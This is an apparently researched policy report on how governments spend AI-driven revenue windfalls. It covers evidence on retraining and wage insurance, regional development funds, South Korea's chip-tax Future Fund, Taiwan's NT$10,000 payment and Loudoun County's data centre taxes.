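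Laid-off office workers would pass the reading test more often, but many would be too qualified for the programme. Most people in the trials were poor, and those in one Per Scholas trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the previous year (Arnold Ventures, 2025). At the WorkAdvance site, applicants who won a place earned about $4,900 a year more in the second and third years than those who did not, an increase of nearly a third. For an accountant who loses a $60,000 job and finds one at $40,000, the same gain would make up only about a quarter of the lost pay.

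Good training also costs more than federal vouchers cover. Per Scholas costs about $8,000 per person and Project QUEST about $14,400. With $50 million a year, a fund could give 20,000 people an average federal voucher or put about 6,000 through a programme like Per Scholas. On the evidence so far, training the smaller group is the better use of the money. In the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, and its trainees gained $28,661 over five years.

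San Antonio has tried to expand this kind of training across the whole city. Its Ready to Work programme, which local taxpayers fund, uses Project QUEST as one of four contractors. By May 2026, more than 6,800 people had completed training and just over 5,000 had found an approved job, according to Axios' *Ready to Work is eyeing AI training for San Antonio* (2026). That is a third of the goal of 15,000 placements. The city has also cut its subsidies for on-the-job training because the programme's director found them underused, according to San Antonio Report. About 75 percent of people who finish a course get an approved job within a year, but some of them would have found one anyway.

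Expanding a training programme may also weaken its effect. If a hospital has 50 vacancies and a programme trains 50 nurses, some of them may take jobs that other nurses would have filled. In France, the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied both who received help with finding a job and how many people in each area received it. Those who were helped gained partly at the expense of other jobseekers, mainly where unemployment was high. Katz and colleagues expect less of this in industries that are short of workers. But a fund set up to deal with mass layoffs would be training people in weak labour markets, where Crépon and colleagues mainly found the problem.

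### Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

The closest evidence on people who lost steady jobs comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US federal programme for workers whose employers cut jobs because of foreign competition. It paid for their retraining and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

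*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used data on about 300,000 displaced workers over 20 years to estimate how Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) affected earnings. Workers could get TAA only if a government investigator decided that trade had caused their layoff. Some investigators approved many more cases than others, and which one handled a case was largely a matter of chance, so the study compared similar workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators. Those who got TAA earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years, because more of them worked and they earned more when they did. But the yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

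The programme therefore helped people through the worst years without putting them permanently ahead. The gains may have faded because the new skills lost value or because workers without TAA slowly caught up. Still, $50,000 is a large benefit for someone who has lost a career, and it arrived when the family most needed it. A trial that ended after three years would have made the programme look like a lasting success, so a fund has reason to keep following its trainees.

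TAA also included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. Someone who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. For example, a worker who went from $45,000 to $37,000 would get $4,000 a year. The law capped each worker's total payments at $10,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so many office workers would not qualify for a new program with the same terms.

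Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked census records of workers and their employers to TAA cases and compared people just above the age limit with people just below it. Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the two years after the layoff. They also earned more in total, mostly because they spent less time out of work. As a check, the economists made the same comparison among workers whose TAA applications had failed. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* shows no gain for this group, with an estimate about $14,000 below zero after four years. This supports the finding that wage insurance, not age, made the difference, but a gap that large where there should be none also suggests that the estimates are imprecise.

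Wage insurance paid for itself even under conservative assumptions, according to Hyman and colleagues, since people who work pay taxes and stop drawing unemployment benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia workers, found that it may do as much for long-run employment and earnings as TAA's training. It is an attractive way to spend a temporary windfall because each person's payments end within two years. It mainly cushions job losses, though it also gets people back to work. Like Virginia's payments to tobacco growers, it can't help young people who never got a first job. Year Up, which finds internships for people aged 18 to 24, suits them better.

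### Retraining workers in AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses federal training records to study people whose old jobs involved many tasks that AI can do, such as customer service and office work. It matches people in 108,215 training spells from 2012 to 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. In the nine months after the programme, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (14 percent) more per quarter than their matches. The gain was about 25 percent smaller than for trainees from less exposed occupations.

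Trainees who aimed for another job with many AI-exposed tasks gained only about $1,040, or 29 percent less. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimated that exposed workers' gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to courses in skills that complement AI. On this evidence, displaced clerks usually have the best chance of higher pay in a different kind of work.

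The gains may still be overstated. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway, which matching can't fully correct. The main estimates cover only people who had earnings in every quarter studied. Nine months is also too short to show whether the gains fade, as Hyman found with TAA. And the gains were largest when employers were struggling to find workers, whereas an earlier review of more than 200 studies by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber suggested that such programmes do more good when unemployment is high. This disagreement matters because funds will most need their training to work after large layoffs.

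Skills that employers wanted ten years ago may also be losing value. Per Scholas and Year Up prepared people for jobs in IT and finance. The most common IT job among Per Scholas trainees in WorkAdvance was computer user support, and AI systems can now do some of that work. Axios reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that US employment in computer systems design and related fields has fallen 5 percent since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. People joined WorkAdvance between 2011 and 2013, so even its ten-year results come mostly from a period before these tools spread.

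Per Scholas changed its training from computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s, with large gains both times. A fund would do better to pay for an organisation that keeps checking what employers want than for a fixed list of courses. Health care training looks safer for now because much of the work is physical, but nursing takes years to learn and some accountants won't want to do it.

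Many people will not need a fund's help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* ranks occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the 34.7 million US workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million have an above-average capacity to adapt. About 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to cope. Training each of them once at Per Scholas's cost per trainee would take about $26 billion, more than 50 times the government's annual spending on WIOA vouchers. Many would not pass Per Scholas's screening, and there might not be enough vacancies for those who did.

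### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Training helps a region only if its graduates can find work there. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a much larger attempt to bring jobs to a region. Congress created it in 1933 to develop one of the poorest parts of the United States. It built dams, roads and canals, sold cheap electricity and promoted the use of fertiliser. Federal subsidies were largest in the 1940s and 1950s and had mostly ended by 1960.

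Moretti and Kline (2014), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the region served by the Tennessee Valley Authority with places where politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. These places seemed suitable for such a programme, so they make a better comparison than the whole country. Farm employment in the Tennessee Valley rose strongly at first, but the gains reversed when the subsidies ended. Manufacturing employment kept growing faster than in the comparison areas long afterwards, by roughly 5 or 6 percent per decade between 1940 and 2000. Factories paid better than farms, so incomes rose too.

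Manufacturing probably lasted because factories attract other factories. A new plant draws suppliers and gives local people experience that the next employer can use, which makes the area more productive. Economists call this agglomeration. Farms gain much less from having other farms nearby, so once the cheap inputs were gone, farmers had little reason to keep extra workers.

In the working paper version, Kline and Moretti (2013) also estimated that the dams, roads and power lines raised national manufacturing productivity by more than enough to cover the programme's cost. But the valley's agglomeration gains were offset by losses elsewhere, because the factories that settled there would otherwise have made other regions more productive. A national AI fund has to count those losses, though a state spending its own money could reasonably ignore them. The fund should therefore prefer projects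 that are worth having wherever they are, such as a rail link or a better electricity grid.

The TVA was also unusually large relative to its region's economy. At its peak in the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth around a tenth of the average household's income there, while Virginia's tobacco commission spent about 0.2 percent of its region's economy a year. The timing helped too, because American manufacturing was still adding jobs and many firms were looking for cheaper places to build. A region that tries to attract factories today faces more competition for fewer jobs.

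### European regional funds

The European Union has spent about a third of its budget on regional development in recent decades. The largest grants go to regions where GDP per person is below 75 percent of the EU average, a category once called Objective 1. The cut-off lets economists compare regions just below it with regions just above. Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich did this in 2010 and found that the grants raised annual growth in GDP per person by about 1.6 percentage points while they lasted. They found no effect on employment growth.

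Regions that lost the grants are a direct test of whether the gains last. Abruzzo, in central Italy, received the highest level of support from 1989 until the end of 1996, by which time it had become too rich to qualify. Guglielmo Barone, Francesco David and Guido de Blasio compared it with a weighted average of similar regions, the method that Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska, and found that Abruzzo grew more slowly after the funding ended. Marco Di Cataldo found that EU money improved the labour market in South Yorkshire, an English region that had lost its coal and steel jobs, but that the region struggled to keep the gains after it lost the top level of support in 2006. In a 2018 study covering four rounds of EU funding, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich also concluded that the effects on growth were short-lived.

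As with Saudi Arabia's building projects, some of the growth was the spending itself, and that part ends when the work does. The roads and training centres may still have been useful.

West Germany had a more lasting result. From 1971 to 1994 it subsidised firms and public facilities in a strip of land along its border with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Von Ehrlich and Seidel compared places just inside the strip with places just outside it. Those inside still had more economic activity in 2010, 16 years after the programme ended. As in the Tennessee Valley, the subsidies had brought in firms and buildings that stayed. But some of the activity had moved from places just outside the strip, so part of the gain was a loss to those places.

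How much a region gains from investment also depends on its ability to use the money. In a 2013 study, Becker and colleagues found that only about 30 percent of the regions with the largest EU grants turned them into faster income growth, and these regions had enough educated workers and good enough local government. This is a problem for any fund that wants to help the places in most trouble, because they are often the least able to use the money well.

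The effect of subsidies also depends on firm size. Chiara Criscuolo, Ralf Martin, Henry Overman and John Van Reenen studied British investment grants using changes in EU rules that altered the maximum subsidy in each area. Raising the maximum by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10 percent and reduced unemployment. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the subsidies without expanding.

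## South Korea and Taiwan: two uses of the AI chip windfall

AI data centres need processors and large amounts of fast memory. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix make most of that memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. The chip boom has brought both governments far more tax revenue than they had budgeted for, without any new tax. In late 2025 Taiwan paid NT$10,000 (about $325) to almost everyone in the country. South Korea's parliament has created a Future Fund, due to open in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion). About a fifth of the money is for projects, and most of the rest will stay in a reserve. The fund has no results yet, but its rules and first budget are public. The rules are clear about what must be deposited but place much weaker limits on withdrawals.

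### How a chip boom became a fund

In the first three months of 2026, Samsung made a record operating profit of 57.2 trillion won and SK hynix made 37.6 trillion, according to Jo (2026) in *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall*. A trillion won is about $750 million at December's exchange rate. By June, the government expected the two companies to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025, according to Jung (2026) in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*.

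The chip industry had recently caused tax shortfalls. Korea's corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, and total tax revenue fell short of the budget three years in a row. These figures come from *Can Korea Turn a Semiconductor Tax Boom Into the Next Growth Cycle?* (2026), an analysis by the local news site Breeze in Busan. When revenue recovered in early 2026, the government raised its revenue forecast for the year by 25.2 trillion won and proposed a supplementary budget of almost exactly that size.

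On 12 May Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, proposed on Facebook giving part of the gains to all citizens as a "national dividend", which the Korean press also calls a citizen dividend. He argued that the whole population had spent half a century building the industrial base behind the chipmakers' success. The gains would otherwise go mainly to shareholders, key engineers and property owners around Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom* (2026) reports that he left open whether the dividend would be start-up money for young people, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, higher pensions or something else.

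It mattered to the chipmakers' shareholders whether Kim meant a new levy on the companies' profits or a way to spend the taxes the companies already paid. His phrase "excess profits" sounds like a levy. But he also wrote in the post that the dividend would be a hollow idea without excess tax revenue, so it depended on existing taxes. He gave Norway's fund as an example, although Norway pays no dividend.

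The labour minister suggested that chipmakers share their gains with lower-paid workers at their suppliers, when some Samsung employees were expecting bonuses of up to 600 million won. President Lee Jae Myung said a form of basic income could be a useful option. The finance minister wanted a sovereign wealth fund, and the budget ministry wanted a fund of its own. Business groups objected that neither the government nor unions should have a say in how companies divide their profits. Other critics said that "excess" profits were hard to define and that oil refiners had also had booms.

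The budget ministry's version became the Future Fund. The government announced it on 21 August and included it in the budget proposal on 1 September. The main opposition party, the People Power Party, opposed it until 2 December, the legal deadline for the budget. That morning the two parties agreed to keep the fund but give the government less freedom to change its spending, and parliament passed the budget and the fund's law in the evening.

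### The rules for deposits and withdrawals

Two kinds of tax revenue enter the fund. The first is revenue that the ministry forecasts above a long-term trend, which is based on the average yearly growth of tax revenue over the past ten years (Jun 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). For example, if 100 trillion won is normal this year and revenue has grown by an average of 5 percent a year, 105 trillion is normal next year. If the ministry forecasts 140 trillion, the extra 35 trillion goes into the fund instead of the general budget.

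The second kind is revenue above the government's budget forecast, which may occur even in a year when receipts are below the trend. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) reports a total of 201.5 trillion won. The September plan was for 162.3 trillion, of which 158.5 trillion was above-trend revenue expected in 2027. The other 39.2 trillion comes from 2026, when receipts beat the budget.

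When receipts fall below the trend, the government can also move money from the fund back to the general budget. From 2023 to 2025, revenue fell short of the budget by a combined 95.7 trillion won. A reserve of 129 trillion won would have covered the entire shortfall, so the fund is large enough to matter in a downturn.

The final division of the money, from 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, is as follows.

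| Use | Trillion won | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Youth account | 6.4 | 3% |
| Growth industries account | 13.7 | 7% |
| Regions account | 9.8 | 5% |
| Education and talent account | 9.0 | 4% |
| Reserve | 129.2 | 64% |
| Other uses | 33.3 | 17% |

The fund's other uses are the least clear. It is supposed to let the government borrow 17.5 trillion won less than planned. Parliament moved 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion out of the fund's accounts and into the general budget and other funds. It also added 4.1 trillion of budget spending charged to the fund. Another 5 trillion is to support the government's housing fund. Together these items come to 33.5 trillion, almost exactly the missing amount, so they probably explain it. But this breakdown is a reconstruction, and the items may overlap, because one of the programmes that moved is rental housing for young people. If it is right,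 the fund supports about 55 trillion won of spending in its first year, not only the 39 trillion in the four accounts.

The law has no equivalent of Norway's 3 percent guideline for yearly spending. The main check is parliament, which approves the fund's plan along with the budget. The original version would have let the government change any major spending item by up to 30 percent without another vote. The December deal lowered the limit to 20 percent, the same as Korean law sets for most other public funds. The limit doesn't apply when the government uses the fund's spare money to repay bonds.

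### Where the trend line falls

A rule that separates normal from temporary revenue needs a good estimate of normal revenue, and Korean tax revenue has been so uneven that the estimate depends heavily on the years chosen. Internal tax revenue, which excludes customs duties and a few other taxes, rose from 182.0 trillion won in 2015 to 352.3 trillion in 2022, or 9.9 percent a year. By 2024 it had fallen to 298.3 trillion, which reduced the average growth rate since 2015 to 5.6 percent. Starting from 300 trillion won, three years of growth at the higher rate gives 398 trillion, and at the lower rate 353 trillion. The 45 trillion won difference is more than the fund will spend on all its projects in 2027.

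Breeze in Busan ran a similar test with two standard methods. One takes the growth rate between the first and last years, and the other fits a line through all the years.

| Trend estimate (trillion won) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between first and last years | 409.1 | 346.0 |
| Line through all the years | 372.4 | 389.4 |
| Difference | 36.8 | 43.4 |

The first method gives a higher trend than the second in 2024 and a lower one in 2025, so neither is consistently more cautious. A ministry could choose a method that raised the trend to put more money in the general budget, or one that lowered it to enlarge the fund. This is a reason to leave the calculation to people who gain nothing from the result, as Chile does with its independent committee on the copper price.

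Each good year also raises the ten-year average used as the trend, so if chip profits stay high, more and more of them will count as normal revenue that the government can spend at once. That is right if the higher profits are permanent, but if they last for years and then fall, the rule will stop saving them too soon. Oil funds that save a fixed share of revenue don't have this problem.

Deposits also depend on forecasts. Norway counts its oil revenue only after receiving it, but Korea has yet to collect the 158.5 trillion won for 2027, and the government has already assigned part of it to projects. In 2023, receipts were 14 percent below the budget. The National Assembly Budget Office, parliament's fiscal research body, expects slightly more above-trend revenue in 2027 than the government does, 167.8 trillion won, so the government's forecast doesn't look inflated. But if the June estimate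 is right, most of the money will come from two companies that sell mainly to the same industry.

### Temporary money and yearly costs

The Budget Office expects no above-trend revenue in 2029 or 2030 (여, 2026, *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율*). Even without a collapse in tax revenue, the fund would have to rely on its reserve, investment returns and any receipts that beat the budget. Two years of projects at the 2027 level would cost 78 trillion won, well over half of the present reserve. Unless 2028 brings large new deposits, the government could use only the remainder to protect the general budget.

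The projects may be hard to stop because much of the spending is not one-time construction. The Budget Office classified 21.2 trillion of the 45.4 trillion won in the original plan, or 47 percent, as likely to recur every year, including a child allowance and a subsidized savings scheme for young people. 임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, counted more than 7 trillion won of cash and direct support in the plan, including a basic income for rural areas. These payments may be good policy in a country with few births and expensive housing, but they cushion people rather than build lasting capacity.

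In December parliament moved the child allowance and the grants for births and marriages out of the fund. The fund now looks more like an investment fund, but the general budget has to pay for these benefits each year. Parliament also added 4.1 trillion won, partly for childcare fees, meals in childcare centres and allowances for war veterans. The reserve covers this added spending for 2027, but veterans will expect the same allowance in 2029. The IMF supported the idea of a buffer but warned against using volatile revenue for permanent commitments.

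The budget ministry said that new and larger programmes would bring further costs, but that it could not reasonably predict them yet (이, 2026, *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*).

A review for parliament's finance committee found that 40 percent of the money for the 129 programmes in the original plan was for existing programmes that had simply moved into the fund, 17 percent was for reorganized ones and 43 percent was for new ones. Total government spending will rise by a record 13.3 percent in 2027, so the windfall isn't just replacing money that the government would have spent anyway. The larger risk is that it pays for a permanent increase in ordinary spending.

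South Korea's September budget implied a deficit of only 0.1 percent of GDP, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. The above-trend revenue is worth about 5 percent of GDP, so without it the same spending would produce a deficit of roughly 5 percent. Ireland has a similar problem with corporate tax from a few multinational companies. It pays into two savings funds, but the country's fiscal council estimates that without the excess corporate tax it would have a deficit of more than 3 percent of its national income in 2026, and that the government saves only about one euro in every six of corporate tax.

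The growth account is easier to defend as spending on lasting capacity, but the finance committee's review found weak items there too, including 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the state power company used to cover. Breeze in Busan distinguishes factories, which Samsung can finance itself, from power lines and shared testing laboratories, which help many smaller firms and which no single company would build. A transmission line stays useful when memory prices fall, while a grant to a profitable chipmaker may only replace money the company would have spent anyway.

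More courses are unlikely to be enough for young people. In South Korea, 71 percent of people aged 25 to 34 have a degree or similar qualification, the highest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But only 80 percent of these graduates have a job, compared with an average of 87 percent across the OECD. Nearly a third of Korean workers are overqualified for their jobs. The youth account would probably do more good by paying for training that leads directly to job vacancies, which is the kind that has had the best results in trials.

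### Should Korea repay its debt first?

The opposition's leader in parliament, Jeong Jeom-sik, argued in November that the government should use the whole reserve, then 104.4 trillion won, to reduce the national debt. He pointed to official projections that the debt would rise from 1,413 trillion won in 2026 to 1,734 trillion in 2030. In his view, the government had used a temporary boom to justify permanent spending. 김 (2026) reports in *미래대응기금 104조, 2028 총선용 여유자금이냐* that he also asked whether the government was keeping the money to hand out before the 2028 parliamentary election. His suspicion is plausible, since Alaska's dividends have been larger in election years since 2020.

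*빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* (여, 2026) describes a more technical case made by 52 economists. The government planned to put 104 trillion won into the reserve while borrowing 100 trillion for the general budget. It paid 4.07 percent on new bonds in October and expected to earn 3.85 percent on the reserve, so it would lose more than 200 billion won a year. The economists wanted the government to save only out of a real surplus, after cutting spending.

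Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's adviser on public finances, replied that the state would still own the 104 trillion won as a financial asset, and that it made no sense to count the debt and ignore the asset. He said a responsible government should both borrow less in good years and save for the next crisis. President Lee added that the reserve would let the government keep spending in a recession without issuing so many bonds.

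Ryu is right about the accounts. The September budget raised the debt by more than 100 trillion won while the deficit was only about 3 trillion, because nearly all the new borrowing matched new savings. Holding both the debt and the savings also costs little in interest. On the final reserve of 129.2 trillion won, the economists' gap of 0.22 percentage points would cost about 280 billion won a year, or roughly $4 per Korean. At September's borrowing cost of 4.25 percent, the annual cost would be about twice as much.

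The Budget Office suggested using 30 trillion won of the reserve to issue fewer bonds, and calculated that this would save 1.23 trillion won a year in interest. But at the government's minimum target return of about 3.8 percent, the same money would earn 1.14 trillion won a year in the fund, so the net saving would be about 90 billion won a year. Reducing debt would be worth much more to a country that paid 9 percent on its loans.

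The reserve gives the government cash in a crisis, when new borrowing might be expensive, but that cash is also easier to spend. If the government repaid debt instead, any later spending would require new bonds, which voters and investors would notice. The critics have some evidence for their worry, because Parliament had already charged new spending to the fund before it opened.

Another risk is that the managers may try to earn more than the government pays on its bonds, which they could do only by buying riskier assets. 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충*, quotes the economist Hong Woo-hyung, who sees the plan as borrowing money to invest in shares. Korean chipmakers' shares would be a poor choice, since they would fall along with tax revenue. Short-term foreign bonds would be safer for this purpose, even if they earned less.

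The December deal partly met the opposition's demands. Planned borrowing for 2027 is now 17.5 trillion won lower than before the fund, and the debt should be 48.0 percent of GDP instead of the 48.3 percent in the September proposal. The law also lets the government repay bonds from the reserve later. Kim Woo-cheol, the economist who heads the Korean Association of Public Finance, criticized that clause as circular, because the state would borrow to fill the fund and then repay bonds from it. Defenders call the deal a reasonable compromise that keeps money for investment and gives parliament more control.

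### What the fund takes from local governments and gives back

South Korea has shared its tax revenue with local governments by formula for decades. They receive 19.24 percent of internal taxes as general grants, and until now local education offices have received another 20.79 percent for schools. The fund changes both. The general grants keep their percentage, but the government first subtracts whatever it puts into the fund, so each 10 trillion won put into the fund reduces the general grants by 1.924 trillion won. The school grants will instead depend on economic growth and the number of school-age children, with a promise that the total won't fall from year to year.

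The old formulas would have given local governments about 30 trillion won and education offices 33 trillion won of the 158.5 trillion won in above-trend revenue for 2027. The fund's regional and education accounts together hold 19 trillion won. The central government can send more money later, and Korea has good reason to stop tying school budgets to chip profits while its number of pupils falls. But the central government now decides when the money arrives and what it is for, and mayors have to apply for project funding instead of receiving unconditional grants.

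The People Power Party objected to this during the negotiations, and the deal includes 15.8 trillion won for local finances, according to *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'* (라, 2026). Of this, 10.8 trillion comes from the 56.2 trillion won by which 2026 revenue exceeded the budget, which is the 19.24 percent share that the old formula would have given. Parliament therefore protected local governments' usual share of the extra 2026 revenue but not of the much larger sum expected in 2027.

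The regions account may still do more for local economies than formula grants did. If all of its 9.8 trillion won went outside the capital region, it would come to about $290 per person there in one year, compared with the roughly $65 per person a year that Virginia's tobacco fund spent. Local governments can also take up to three years to spend the money, which reduces the pressure to start too many projects at once. But the regions have a large gap to close, because output per worker around Seoul is about 25 percent higher than in Korea's other big metropolitan areas and has been growing faster than the national average.

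Busan, the country's second city, is one place to check whether the money works. Its financial plan, based on the city's 2026 budget, projects the following revenue.

| Busan's revenue (trillion won) | 2026 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-source revenue | 6.77 | 7.17 | 1.5% |
| Transfers | 9.44 | 11.02 | 3.9% |

Busan already expected transfers to grow, in won, by almost four times as much as the revenue it raises itself, which would fall from 42 to 39 percent of the total. If inflation is around 2 percent, the city's own revenue will shrink in real terms. These figures make a good baseline because they describe what the city expected without the fund's projects. If own-source revenue grew as fast as transfers instead, it would reach 7.9 trillion won in 2030, about 0.7 trillion more than planned, and new firms and better wages might account for some of the difference.

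One year's rise in Busan's own revenue would not prove much. Korean cities collect a lot of tax on property sales, so a housing boom could increase that revenue without any new industry. Construction on the fund's projects would also increase it temporarily. A fair test would leave out property taxes, wait until construction ended and compare Busan with cities that received less. A data centre in Busan could fail this test even if it cost billions, since it would import most of its equipment and employ few people.

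### Taiwan's NT$10,000 for everyone

Taiwan's tax revenue exceeded its budget by about NT$528 billion in 2024, helped by AI-related exports and a busy stock market. President Lai Ching-te's cabinet wanted to spend NT$410 billion on a special programme to counter the effects of US tariffs and strengthen national security. But the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, have a majority in parliament. In July 2025 they removed NT$100 billion for the state power company from the bill and added about NT$235 billion for cash payments, bringing the total to NT$545 billion.

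A special act let the government spend the money through a separate budget instead of the ordinary yearly one. Citizens of any age or income were eligible, as were some foreign residents, including permanent residents. The payments began in November 2025, and people could receive the money in a bank account or collect it from a cash machine or post office. There was no deposit rule or reserve, and the act did not commit the government to paying again.

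Supporters argued that the state had collected more than it needed and should return the surplus. An equal payment also helps the poorest most, since NT$10,000 was about a third of the monthly minimum wage but a small part of a chip engineer's pay. Shops and restaurants would benefit when people spent it. A payment to everyone needs little administration and avoids the bad loans and favoured projects that damaged several regional funds.

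The premier, Cho Jung-tai, objected that legislators had overstepped the constitution, which bars them from increasing the cabinet's proposed spending. The government also argued that one year's surplus did not make the country debt-free, and that Taiwan needed the money for defence and for industries that the tariffs would hurt. The cabinet eventually carried out the law.

The payment cost Taiwan less in future income than its critics implied. Had the government saved the money and spent 3 percent of it a year, as Norway does, each person would have gained about NT$300 a year. Repaying debt would have saved even less, because Taiwan borrows at very low interest rates. The power company's NT$100 billion was not clearly an investment either, since the company's losses came largely from keeping electricity cheap. The stronger criticism is that a single payment gave an unemployed clerk the same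 amount as a TSMC engineer and did nothing to improve the prospects of workers and places that had not benefited from the chip boom.

Taiwan has also considered a sovereign wealth fund, which Lai promised to set up in May 2025, two months before parliament voted for the cash. The country has foreign reserves of about $600 billion, but these are not spare public money, because the central bank issued Taiwanese currency and its own debt to buy them. The bank has long insisted that any fund would have to pay for the dollars it took. A fund would therefore need tax revenue or borrowing, and the cash payment used up a large part of one year's surplus.

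The NT$10,000 payment followed a similar one in 2023, when the government gave people NT$6,000 each from the previous year's surplus revenue. The cabinet itself had proposed that earlier payment. Two payments in less than three years have given voters reason to expect another whenever revenue exceeds the budgeted amount.

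## Loudoun County, Virginia: a local government living on data centre taxes

South Korea and Taiwan collect most of their chip windfall through national taxes. In the United States, a county can collect an AI windfall by taxing the data centres on its land. Loudoun County, a wealthy area of about 450,000 people near Washington, has done this on the largest scale. It expects $1.3 billion from data centres in 2027, according to Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback*, or about $2,900 per resident. Since 2016 the county has cut its property tax rate by 30 percent while spending more on schools, staff and construction, but it has put only a small part of the revenue into reserves. Most of the places where AI threatens jobs have no such revenue.

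### How a data centre pays local tax

Data centres pay Loudoun two main taxes. One is the property tax on land and buildings, which homeowners also pay. The other is a yearly tax on business equipment, mostly computers, at $4.15 per $100 of taxable value. Virginia's counties reduce that value every year on a fixed schedule, and companies usually replace the computers after about five years.

Suppose a county taxes computers on 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year and on 10 percentage points less each year after that. At Loudoun's rate, $100 million of computers would bring in the following tax revenue.

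| Year | Taxable value (millions) | Tax (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2.08 |
| 2 | $40 | $1.66 |
| 3 | $30 | $1.25 |
| 4 | $20 | $0.83 |
| 5 | $10 | $0.42 |
| 6, with new computers | $50 | $2.08 |

A county's tax income is steadier when its data centres vary in age, but a construction boom raises that income above the level it can sustain. While most of the computers are one or two years old, the county taxes them on about 45 percent of their cost. Once construction stops and the ages even out, the average falls to 30 percent. Revenue then drops by a third, even if no data centre closes and every company replaces its computers on time. Expensive AI chips could offset some of the drop, because the replacements may cost more than the old machines.

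Loudoun has often misjudged its data centre tax revenue. In the 2018 fiscal year it collected $195.2 million from the computer tax, $40 million more than budgeted, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that the county overestimated the revenue a few years later, because power grid problems delayed companies' upgrades, and underestimated it the next year.

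Competition between counties also limits the revenue. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by JLARC, the audit commission that reviewed the state's tobacco fund, compared what counties would collect from the same $150 million of computers. Over five years the total ranged from $0.4 million to $10.8 million, because some counties had cut their rates to attract the industry.

### What Loudoun did with the money

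Data centres supplied 31 percent of Loudoun's local revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. They now supply about 40 percent of the general fund, which pays for schools and most services, according to Planetizen's *Data centers can bring in millions in tax revenue*.

The county has used the money most visibly to lower its property tax rate, from $1.145 per $100 of a home's value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025. Rising house prices have cancelled much of the benefit. A home that has gained 42 percent in value since 2016 gets the same bill it did then. The county kept the rate at $0.805 for 2026, and the local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill would still rise by about $141. The county's elected board of supervisors cut the car tax to make up for the increase.

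Each cent on the real estate tax rate was worth $17.3 million in the proposed budget for fiscal year 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. At that value, the 34-cent cut costs the county about $590 million a year. Some of the cut would probably have happened anyway, since counties often lower their rates when property values rise. Data centre owners also benefit, because their land and buildings are taxed at the same rate as homes.

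Much of the rest pays for recurring costs, as coal money did in Kentucky. The 2027 budget gives the schools $105 million more and adds 234 county jobs, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group.

Construction is a better use of unstable revenue, because a county can postpone a road in a bad year. Loudoun's latest six-year building plan costs $4.25 billion, $475 million more than the plan of two years earlier. Local taxes supply $347 million of the increase and new borrowing supplies $64 million. The schools and roads will outlast the computers taxed to fund them, and the county will owe less than if it had borrowed the money.

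Loudoun set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund in 2023 to protect its budget from swings in data centre taxes. The proposed 2026 budget put $47.7 million into it. If data centre revenue fell by a fifth, the county would lose about $260 million a year. The 2026 contribution would cover about two months of that loss. Replacing the rest with property tax would add about 12 cents to the rate and raise every owner's bill by about 15 percent.

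The county ended the 2024 fiscal year with a large surplus, which gave it a chance to save more. Officials had budgeted cautiously because of a new state law on valuing data centres and doubts about the power supply. Blue Ridge Leader reported that a committee of supervisors then proposed uses for more than $240 million, of which only $60 million was for reserves and a trust for retired employees' benefits.

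### The county's policy on dependence

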